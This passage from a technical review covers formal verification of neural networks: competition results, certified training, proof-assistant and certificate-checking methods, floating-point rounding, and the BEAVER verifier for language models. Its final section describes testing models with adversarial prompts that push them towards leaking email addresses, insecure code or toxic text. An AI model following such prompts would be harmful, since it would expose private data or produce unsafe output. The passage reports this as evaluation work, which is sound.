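The wrong-answer column counts both false proofs and counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Agate, an unfinished verifier, had 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames partly on a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on safeNLP, where it solved 963 of the 1,080 problems but scored zero. α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where the usual searches don't find them. It solved 59 of the 60 problems, but the penalty put it behind Vibecheck, which solved 53 and made no mistakes.

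In the 2026 report, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, while no other verifier reported more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, so a program that answered "proved" every time would probably also have scored 200. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its ViT result is weak evidence of progress.

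Something similar happened a year earlier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs for 200 problems. On the same problems, α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems had both a "proof" and a counterexample. Under an alternative scoring that allowed for tiny rounding differences, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples on this benchmark, with no recorded errors.

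Some entrants do not aim to be sound on every problem. NNV has a statistical mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and SobolBox's developer describes its "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. A user therefore has to check which method produced a verifier's answer before relying on it.

The 2025 competition had seven verifiers in its final results and 16 benchmarks in its main part. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, and its results on benchmarks that appeared in both years suggest steady but uneven progress:

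| Benchmark | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 129 | 160 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 175 | 177 | 200 |
| ViT | 125 | 123 | 200 |
| YOLO (finds objects in pictures) | 61 | 66 | 72 |
| Power grid | 63 | 68 | 69 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 36 | 45 |

Many individual problems change from year to year, so small differences mean little. Other verifiers improved more. On a benchmark of networks for databases and video streaming, PyRAT went from solving 40 of 194 problems to solving 163, after its team moved it to a machine with a GPU.

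### How large a network can be

VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. The language model Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025 with open weights, has about a trillion, or more than 7,000 times as many. The ViT networks are a better comparison because they are transformers, like language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one of the standard operations to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

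*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also computes bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, taking about one second per sample for the first layer. In these tests, ordinary linear bounds were looser than interval bounds, although they had been tighter on small models. The results describe what happens inside a layer when its input changes slightly, but do not cover the text that the whole model produces.

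### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. This one gives the same output as the earlier example for every x from −1 to 1:

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Interval bounds prove the property here without any splitting. The inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the outer one receives a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and y therefore lies between 0 and 0.5. Rewriting can also make a network harder to verify. The competition creates harder problems with a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs.

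Certified training is meant to produce networks that are easy to verify. Training with interval bounds computes limits on the network's scores for all allowed changes to an example and reduces the largest error that those limits permit, whereas ordinary training reduces the error on the unchanged example. Training with interval bounds therefore favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Current methods usually combine the interval-based error with a more ordinary one, because using intervals alone restricts the network too much.

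The restriction lowers accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

| Pictures and allowed change per colour value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
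|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Good networks without this training classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Getting guarantees for changes of up to 2/255 lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and the guarantee covers only about two thirds of the pictures. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy falls by nearly forty points and the guarantee covers only about one third. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely such small, deliberate changes are compared with ordinary mistakes.

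The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. The standard network is robust to changes of 2/255 on at least 66.0 per cent of the pictures, and on 72.6 per cent if the property holds in every case that timed out. For the wide network the range is 60.3 to 74.6 per cent, so it is unclear which network is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts took almost 35 days of computing. Kaulen chose 60 problems of varying difficulty from these tests for the competition, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them within the competition's shorter time limits.

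### What a failed attempt looks like

A verifier that does not prove a property normally returns "unknown", runs out of time or reports a counterexample.

An "unknown" result usually comes from a method that does not use splitting. In the example, linear relaxation alone finds y ≤ 0.75, but the property requires y ≤ 0.6, so the verifier can neither prove nor disprove it. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the property is false. If the bound was too loose, a verifier that splits may succeed. The result can also mean that the verifier does not support some part of the network, so it helps to read the log before buying more computing time.

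A timeout also leaves the property undecided, because the splitting verifier stopped with cases left to check. Reluplex ran out of time on the seventh aircraft property, yet in 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 aircraft problems, including that one, within about two minutes each. The cases a verifier finished before the timeout remain proved. If it had finished only x ≤ 0 in the example, the property would be proved for that half of the range, and a user could report this weaker result. For local robustness, a user can also retry with a smaller allowed change, since halving it may make the proof much easier.

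A counterexample disproves the property if it is genuine. Had the property been y ≤ 0.4, a verifier could have returned x = 0.5, where y is 0.5. Anyone can check this by running the network once, and should do so on the software and hardware that will run it in practice. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. Even if the counterexample is genuine, the fault may lie in the stated range of inputs rather than in the network, as in the earlier example of a switch that reads 0.97.

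## Connecting a network proof to a proof assistant and to the running code

When a network verifier reports that a property holds, the report comes from a large program that nobody has proved correct. In the 2026 competition, verifiers gave more than a thousand wrong answers, most of them from one unfinished tool. The report is also not a theorem in a proof assistant, so anyone who wants to use it in a proof about a whole car or medical device first has to bring the result into the assistant.

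The verifier also reads a different version of the network from the one people train and run. A training program usually exports the network to an ONNX file, and other software later runs it. *TorchLean* points out that some exporters record only the operations performed in one sample run. Suppose a program doubles its output whenever its input has a negative average. If the sample input has a positive average, the exported file omits the doubling, and a property proved about the file may not hold for the program when the input has a negative average.

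Researchers have closed the first gap by defining the network inside the assistant, by checking a certificate that the verifier writes, by proving the verifier itself, and by importing its answer as an assumption. The example network from the previous section is enough to show how most of this works:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The property is again y ≤ 0.6.

### Defining the network inside the proof assistant

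A network is a function, so one can write it down in the assistant's own logic. In Lean, the example and its proof look like this:

```lean
noncomputable def relu (x : ℝ) : ℝ := max 0 x
noncomputable def net (x : ℝ) : ℝ := relu x - relu (x - 1/2)

theorem net_le (x : ℝ) : net x ≤ 3/5 := by
  unfold net relu
  rcases le_total x 0 with h | h
  · rw [max_eq_left h]
    linarith [le_max_left (0:ℝ) (x - 1/2)]
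  · rw [max_eq_right h]
    linarith [le_max_right (0:ℝ) (x - 1/2)]
```

The proof splits on the sign of x, as a verifier would. The square brackets contain the facts that the second ReLU is at least 0 and at least x − 1/2. The tactic "linarith" finishes each case by linear arithmetic, and the kernel checks the result.

Nobody wants to type in the weights of a trained network. Brucker and Stell (2026), in *Formalizing Neural Networks*, provide a command for Isabelle that reads networks from TensorFlow.js, a version of the TensorFlow library for web browsers. TensorFlow.js stores a network's structure in a text file and its weights in a binary file. The command combines the two and defines the network in Isabelle. Their documentation gives the example of a 12-byte weight file, which holds three numbers: about −4.73, −4.61 and 2.27. The unit they belong to has two inputs a and b and computes

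−4.73a − 4.61b + 2.27

before it applies its activation function. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this sum is positive when both are 0 and negative otherwise, and a proof has just four cases to check.

Brucker and Stell offer several models of a network. One treats it as a graph of connected units, as textbooks do. Another treats it as a sequence of layers, represented with either lists or matrices. Lists suit proofs about a particular network, while matrices suit theorems about networks in general. They proved that the models agree on the networks that both can represent, so a user can prove a general theorem with matrices and apply it to a network stored as lists.

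Verifying a network purely in a proof assistant leaves the smallest trusted base, but it does not scale well. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report in *Vehicle* that the largest network verified this way by 2025 had a few hundred units. One obstacle is that a trained network has no designer's reasoning for a proof to follow. Another is supporting the formats that networks come in. PyTorch, the most common training library, has about 3,500 operations, and the earlier developments in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra supported three.

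TorchLean covers far more operations. A user defines a network in Lean or imports it, and TorchLean turns it into a graph whose nodes are all operations with mathematical definitions. Lean can interpret this graph over real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Interval and linear bounds therefore apply to the same graph that Lean runs, without an export step.

TorchLean's developers tried it on 30 problems about networks that read handwritten digits:

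| Method | Where it ran | Proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.1 s |
| Linear bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.6 s |
| Linear bounds with tuned slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.2 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.4 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.7 s |

Staying inside Lean meant losing more than half of the proofs. The Lean rows also give a weaker guarantee than they appear to, because the program behind them used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about. These six results therefore depend on Lean's compiler and on the processor's arithmetic, unlike the theorem about the example network above.

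### Checking a certificate

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to supply a proof that a simpler program can check. For ReLU networks, this proof can be a list of multipliers.

In the example, write h for the second ReLU's output. A counterexample needs y ≥ 0.6. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x, and h is at least x − 0.5 as always, so a counterexample would satisfy both of these:

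```
x − h ≥  0.6
h − x ≥ −0.5
------------
    0 ≥  0.1
```

Adding them cancels both variables and leaves something impossible, so there is no counterexample with x ≥ 0. If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0. The inequalities are then −h ≥ 0.6 and h ≥ 0, which add up to 0 ≥ 0.6. The whole certificate is a small tree:

| Case | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU active (x ≥ 0) | x − h ≥ 0.6 and h − x ≥ −0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0 ≥ 0.1 |
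| First ReLU inactive (x ≤ 0) | −h ≥ 0.6 and h ≥ 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 ≥ 0.6 |

The general rule is the Farkas lemma. Each inequality is first written as "something ≥ 0" and each equation as "something = 0". One can then multiply each equation by any number and each inequality by any nonnegative number, and add the results. If all the variables cancel and leave a negative number, the constraints have no solution, because any solution would make the sum zero or more. By the lemma, the converse also holds, so suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution.

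The multipliers need not be 1. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues ask whether a network with output y = 2f₂ − f₁ can reach 4, where f₁ and f₂ are the outputs of two ReLUs. When the second ReLU is inactive, −f₂ ≥ 0. Adding twice that inequality to f₁ ≥ 0, y − 4 ≥ 0 and the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 gives the contradiction −4 ≥ 0.

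The verifier Marabou gets the multipliers as a by-product of its search with the simplex method. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for its certificates in Imandra, an industrial proof assistant for programs in a subset of the language OCaml. The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. At each split on a ReLU, it confirms that the network really contains this ReLU. Otherwise the two cases might leave out some inputs.
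2. It tightens the limits on the variables to match each case.
3. At the end of each branch, it multiplies and adds the constraints as the certificate directs, and confirms that the variables cancel and a negative number remains.
4. It accepts the certificate if every branch passes.

The checker doesn't search, choose where to split or solve linear programs, the tasks that make up most of a verifier. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts, the constraints have no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree, using only the easy half of the Farkas lemma at the end of each branch and, at each split, the fact that the two cases together cover every solution. The harder half of the lemma is not part of the trusted base, because if Marabou fails to find good multipliers, the checker rejects the certificate and the property stays unproved.

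They tested the checker on two sets of networks. The times are averages per problem.

| Network | ReLUs | Certificates checked | Marabou's search | Unproved C++ checker | Proved checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collision prediction | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The proved checker took between four and five times as long as the original search, although checking a certificate should be faster than searching. The C++ times show that the slowness isn't inherent in the method. Desmartin and colleagues attribute it to exact arithmetic and linked lists, which are convenient in proofs but slow for networks in which most coefficients are zero. The test left out 50 certificates of 5 megabytes or more, and it ran with some of Marabou's optimisations switched off because the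 Farkas lemma does not directly justify them.

The theorem is about the list of constraints at the top of the tree. That list is only sure to describe the network in the file if the unverified code that read the file is correct. A bug in that code could result in a valid certificate for a different network.

Verifiers based on linear bounds can also produce certificates. In the case x ≥ 0, α,β-CROWN may try many slopes α before choosing 1. A checker needs only the final value to confirm that α lies between 0 and 1 and compute the bound once, as x − 1 × (x − 0.5) = 0.5. TorchLean accepts certificates of this kind, which contain the bounds, the slopes and the ReLU states that the verifier assumed. This is sensible because the GPU can do the compute-heavy tuning, and Lean's check doesn't rely on that tuning being correct.

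### Proving the verifier

A verifier that has been proved correct does not need to produce certificates. Desmartin and colleagues call such a proof "close to infeasible" for a mature verifier such as Marabou, which is a complex library for several platforms. They wrote this before the very long machine-written proofs described earlier, and their judgement may not last. But those proofs mostly showed that programs do not crash, while a soundness proof must also cover all of the verifier's mathematics. Each new optimisation would also need a new proof, whereas a certificate checker can stay the same as long as the certificate format does.

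A simple verifier is a more realistic target. In 2025, Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote and verified a robustness certifier in Dafny. It relies on a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. For example, the two-pixel network from the section on properties answers "left" when a − b is positive. If each pixel changes by at most δ, a − b changes by at most 2δ. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the difference is 0.2, so the answer cannot change for any δ below 0.1. The certifier computes the limit once for the whole network, and then each input needs only a comparison.

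Such a limit has to hold everywhere, so it is often much looser than the bounds a verifier computes around one input. TorchLean's interval bounds have a similar weakness. They have the most complete soundness proof of any part of its verifier, but they settled none of the 30 digit problems.

### Importing the result into a larger proof

A property of a network is seldom what people ultimately care about. They want to know that the car stays on the road, and this depends on the wind, the sensors and the ordinary software around the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split such a claim into two:

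- The trained network has property ψ.
- For every function f with property ψ, the system that uses f as its controller is safe.

A network verifier proves the first claim. The second does not mention any weights, so it suits a proof assistant.

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a crosswind that pushes it sideways. The wind changes by at most 1 at each step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is off by at most 0.25. The network reads the current measurement s₁ and the previous one s₂, and returns a change in sideways velocity. It must satisfy

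|s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s₂| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |f(s₁, s₂) + 2s₁ − s₂| < 1.25

The numbers come from the safety proof. An ideal controller would return s₂ − 2s₁, which cancels both the car's distance from the centre and its sideways drift. Let d be the difference between the network's output and this ideal, e₁ and e₂ the errors in the two measurements, and w the next change in the wind. Substituting these into the equations of motion gives

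next position = e₂ − 2e₁ + d + w

The four terms are at most 0.25, 0.5, 1.25 and 1 in size, and d is strictly below its limit, so the total is less than 3 and the car is still on the road. This means its next measurement is within 3.25, so the network's property applies again at the following step. By induction, this invariant holds for any number of steps. Automatic tools that track the network and the car together rarely handle more than a few hundred steps.

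The language Vehicle connects the two claims. The user works through these steps:

1. Write the property once in Vehicle, in units such as metres.
2. Train the network, optionally with a penalty that Vehicle generates from the property.
3. Have Vehicle translate the property into questions for Marabou and run them.
4. Export the property to a proof assistant, where the network appears as an unknown function that has it.
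5. Prove in the assistant that the whole system is safe.

The third step is easy to get wrong by hand. The car's network expects measurements rescaled from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1. In Daggitt and colleagues' 2025 version of the example, the limit of 3.25 therefore becomes 0.90625, and half of the conclusion turns into this search for a counterexample:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

Neither 3.25 nor 1.25 appears in it. A reviewer can judge the property in Vehicle without knowing anything about the rescaling.

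In Rocq and Imandra, the exported property is an axiom. A reviewer can find it in Rocq by listing a theorem's assumptions. If Marabou was wrong about the network, the axiom still does not make Rocq's logic inconsistent, because some function, such as the ideal controller, has the property. The safety theorem remains valid but does not apply to the network in the car.

The same happens if somebody retrains the network after the proof. Vehicle guards against this by storing a hash of the network file, a short value that changes when the file does. Whenever Agda and Rocq check the proof, they call Vehicle to compare the stored hash with the current file's, without running Marabou again. The Isabelle and Imandra versions do not have this check yet, so their users must check for themselves that the file is still the one Marabou verified.

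The 2026 paper's second example is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network reads the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The concentration from a single dose D after time t is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The dose peaks at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then fades. The network's property is that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak never exceeds a safe limit. If the doses are far enough apart for each to have peaked before the next, the older doses only fade from then on, so the total stays below the limit at every moment and after any number of doses. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in about 1,200 lines of Rocq, with existing libraries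 for derivatives and exponentials.

Marabou verified a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Daggitt and colleagues trained it only to show that a network can meet the specification. Meeting the specification does not show that a network treats patients well, because a network that never gives any drug would also meet it. The property covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and ages from 18 to 89, so the proof does not apply to a healthy reading of 36.4 °C.

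Adding a proof assistant to Vehicle takes little work. Vehicle's supporting library needed 178 new lines of code for Isabelle, which already had a suitable library for tables of numbers, and 1,739 for Imandra, which did not. Each assistant also needed fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle itself. All the assistants can share the 64,000 lines that deal with training and network verifiers.

| Approach | Largest network shown | Cost | Unproved parts that users still trust |
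|---|---|---|---|
| Prove everything in the assistant | A few hundred units | Much slower than a network verifier | The import of the weights |
| Check a certificate (Desmartin and colleagues) | 137 ReLUs | 4.6 to 4.8 times the search | The reading of the network file |
| Import the answer (Daggitt and colleagues) | Hidden layers of 128 and 64 units | No extra computing; 1,200 lines for the system proof | Marabou and Vehicle's compiler |

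The approaches in the last two rows are compatible. An imported property is a precisely stated assumption, and a checked certificate could later replace it without changing the system proof. Daggitt and colleagues plan to make this replacement. Until then, importing is the practical choice for anyone who needs a theorem about a whole system, provided that the report of the proof lists the verifier's result as an assumption.

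### Real numbers and rounding

All of these methods can prove a theorem that is true for real numbers but false for the running network, because the network rounds its values, normally to 32-bit floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits.

As *TorchLean* recounts, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited such errors in 2020 to refute robustness claims.

An artificial network makes the problem easy to see:

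z = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

In real arithmetic, z equals x for x between 0 and 5, so z ≤ 6 is true. But near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart. For x = 5, the sum rounds up to 100,000,008, and the network returns 8. If the computer did the subtraction before adding x, it would get 5. The result depends on the order of operations, which an ONNX file does not fully specify.

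Trained networks seldom have such large constants, and their errors are usually tiny. Manino and colleagues give a more natural example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, it never decreases. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The computer rounds it up, so the divisor is slightly too large and the result is too small.

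Some floating-point errors are large. The logarithm of e¹⁰⁰ is 100, but a program that computes e¹⁰⁰ first returns infinity, because e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Networks that output probabilities use similar formulas, and careful programmers rearrange them to avoid the overflow.

Verifiers also round their own calculations, so a bound of 0.60000001 could come out as 0.6 and appear to prove the property. Exact arithmetic in a certificate checker removes this error but doesn't address rounding in the network. Brucker and Stell's import command turns 32-bit weights into exact real numbers by default, so a theorem about the imported network doesn't account for that rounding either.

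### How the competition treats near misses

Because of rounding, the organisers of the 2026 competition had to decide what counts as a counterexample. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem being checked, because a property can be true as written but false when its limits are loosened slightly. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

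Under the 2026 rule, the input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime and look at the output:

| Output of the reference run | Points | Does it count against a verifier that reported a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property exactly as written | Full | Yes |
| Misses by at most 0.0001 | Full | No |
| Misses by more | Penalty | No |

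In the original example, y never exceeds 0.5, so the property y ≤ 0.50005 holds. A verifier that returns x = 0.7 as a counterexample misses by 0.00005 but gets full points, as does a verifier that proves the property. The rule is fair to both teams, but anyone who uses the results to learn about a network should ignore counterexamples from the second row.

The reference run also rounds, so the rule does not determine which answer is right over the real numbers. For the artificial network above, x = 5 would count as a valid counterexample to z ≤ 6 if the reference run adds before it subtracts. A verifier that had correctly proved the property for real numbers would then lose 150 points.

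### Verifying the floating-point program

The alternative is to treat the network as an ordinary C program and verify it with tools that follow every rounding step. Manino and colleagues' test of eight such tools shows that this is far from practical. They knew the right answer to nearly all of their 912 examples in advance, because they tried every 32-bit input for functions of one variable and built the other networks to have a known answer. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per example.

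| Examples | Number | Correct answers (average) | Wrong answers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions such as eˣ | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks built for the test | 380 | 6–10% | 0–4% |
| Controllers from the network competition | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability networks from the same competition | 35 | 0% | 0% |

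CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its later 2025 version got 231 right and ten wrong, and the 2026 version got 114 right and none wrong. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified, with its competition settings.

The competition's controllers have at most a few hundred units, which network verifiers handle easily when they ignore rounding. The translation to C also gives a rough idea of how often rounding matters. Of 208 properties that network verifiers had refuted, 206 still had a working counterexample in the C program. For the other two, none of the eleven known counterexamples still worked. Rounding therefore rarely changed the answer for these properties, but testing refutations doesn't show how many proofs would fail.

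TorchLean defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic in Lean, down to the individual bits. Its developers proved that the basic operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows. One step in the search for a controller took about 1,212 seconds in this arithmetic, some 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds it took in PyTorch. The proof still assumes that the processor behaves as the Lean definition specifies. GPU code can add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so TorchLean treats agreement between the GPU code and the definition as an assumption to test.

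For most networks, it is easier to prove a slightly stronger property over the real numbers and leave room for rounding. The car's safety proof currently has no room, since its limits add up to exactly 3, the distance from the centre line to the edge of the road. If Marabou proves the network's property with 1.24 in place of 1.25, the running network can differ from the real-valued one by up to 0.01 and the car still stays on the road. The remaining step is to prove that the rounding error is below 0.01. TorchLean includes theorems for adding up rounding errors through a network, and the total should be far smaller than 0.01 for a small controller with moderate weights. The proof has to use the actual weights, because some networks have much larger errors, such as the artificial network, where a single addition produces an error of 3.

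## What can be proved about a large language model

With its weights fixed, a large language model is, like any other trained network, a function. It takes a text divided into tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. Size is one obstacle to verifying such a model, since verifiers based on bound propagation already have difficulty with transformers of 76,000 parameters, and language models have billions.

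A language model gives each token a probability proportional to eᶻ, where z is the token's score, and the program running the model then chooses a token at random. Because eᶻ is never zero, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. The claim that a model never gives a harmful reply is therefore false unless the program discards unlikely tokens before it chooses. A more useful claim puts a limit on the probability of a harmful reply.

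Long replies make that probability hard to compute. A reply of 32 tokens is only a sentence or two, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁵ possible replies of that length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run a model, without looking inside it, may have to try every input in the worst case.

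Nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmless", and by Rice's theorem no program can decide in general whether code is secure. Researchers replace such requirements with a test, a program that accepts or rejects each reply. The test might look for forbidden words or use a score from another network. Any theorem is then about the test rather than the original requirement. A test that rejects every reply containing the word "bomb" would count a polite refusal that repeats the word as harmful.

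### Bounding the chance that a reply passes

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a verifier that takes one model, one prompt and one test. It computes limits on this number:

P = the sum of μ(s) over all complete replies s that pass the test

Here μ(s) is the probability of the reply s, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER explores the possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. It works as follows:

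1. It picks the most probable sequence that is still open. At first this is the empty sequence, with probability 1.
2. If the sequence is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once and adds every possible next token as a new open sequence.
3. If the sequence is a complete reply, BEAVER applies the test and records its probability as passing or failing.
4. It stops when every open sequence has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs.

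The lower bound on P is the probability recorded as passing. The upper bound adds the probability still undecided, since all of it might turn out to pass.

In a simplified version of Wadhwa and colleagues' example, the prompt asks for a command that lists the files in a folder. The test rejects any reply containing "rm", the command that deletes files. The tolerance is 0.09.

| Step | Sequence | What BEAVER does | Passing | Failing | Open |
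|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | Runs the model: "ls" 0.70, "rm" 0.12, other tokens 0.18 in total | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | ls | Runs the model: end of reply 0.60, other tokens 0.10 in total | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | ls, end | Applies the test, which accepts | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | rm | Runs the model: end of reply 0.10, other tokens 0.02 in total | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | rm, end | Applies the test, which rejects | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

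The probabilities are for whole sequences. For instance, the model produces "ls" with probability 0.7 and then ends the reply six times out of seven, so the whole sequence has probability 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6. If each of the remaining sequences has a probability below 0.09, BEAVER stops here, and P lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The user also sets a threshold. At 0.95, BEAVER certifies the prompt as risky, because P is at most 0.9 even if every open sequence leads to a reply that passes. At 0.5, BEAVER would certify the prompt as safe, and at 0.8 the prompt would remain undecided.

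The bounds are sound because every possible reply either has a recorded verdict or belongs to exactly one open sequence. Running the model only divides a sequence's probability among its continuations, so no probability is lost and the user can stop at any time. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens and adds their probability to the upper bound. For some tests, it can reject a sequence early. In the example, no continuation of "rm" can pass, so BEAVER could count the whole 0.12 as failing without step 4.

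Taking the most probable sequence first is the best order because it requires the fewest runs of the model. A sequence is never more probable than its own beginning, so any verifier that explores the tree this way must run the model on every unfinished sequence above the tolerance. BEAVER runs it only on those sequences, of which there are three in the example. The method is a form of branch and bound, but it gets its numbers by running the network and never has to bound a ReLU, so it works on models with 70 billion parameters. It is limited by the number of likely replies, which grows with their length.

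### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on three tasks, using five models with downloadable weights. Each task had 300 prompts, all with added instructions that push the model towards a bad reply.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | When a reply fails | Longest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A person's email address, after five examples | It contains an address from a list of 3,294 in the Enron company's published emails | 16 tokens |
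| Secure code | The next lines of a C or C++ program, cut just before an insecure line | It matches one of 64 patterns of insecure code | 32 tokens |
| Toxicity | The rest of a sentence | A classifier called Detoxify scores any part of it from the start as 0.5 or more | 32 tokens |

The threshold was 0.9, so "risky" means the model gives a failing reply more than 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the number of prompts certified risky, certified safe and left undecided.

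| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER settled most of the privacy prompts because email addresses are short and the models put most of their probability on a few candidates. It left at least 40 per cent of the secure-code prompts unsettled for every model. A prompt in either of the two harder tasks took about two minutes.

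Adding up the probabilities of distinct replies drawn at random is also sound, but much less efficient, because it keeps drawing the same likely replies and generates them in full each time. On toxicity, this method certified 52 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, compared with BEAVER's 281, and used more than three times as many model runs.

BEAVER is better at proving prompts unsafe than proving them safe. A "safe" prompt at this threshold can still produce a failing reply one time in ten, which few developers would accept for anything serious. To certify a prompt safe at a threshold of 0.999, the failing and open probabilities together must be at most 0.001. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B with a tolerance of 0.0001, the open probability on secure code averaged 0.153 after more than 6,000 model runs per prompt. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance required five to seven times as many runs.

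Each verdict also covers only one exact prompt. To generalize, Wadhwa and colleagues drew prompts at random from a large collection and used ordinary statistics. They found with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the privacy prompts in that collection are risky for each of the five models. This result applies only to their collection of hostile prompts, and people who use these models normally would see fewer failures.

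The verdict also depends on the test and the settings. When Qwen3-4B always picked the most probable token instead of choosing at random, the number of risky secure-code prompts fell from 103 to 85. In an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising the Detoxify cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number that were risky for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. A report of a BEAVER result should therefore include the exact prompt, test, length limit and sampling settings.

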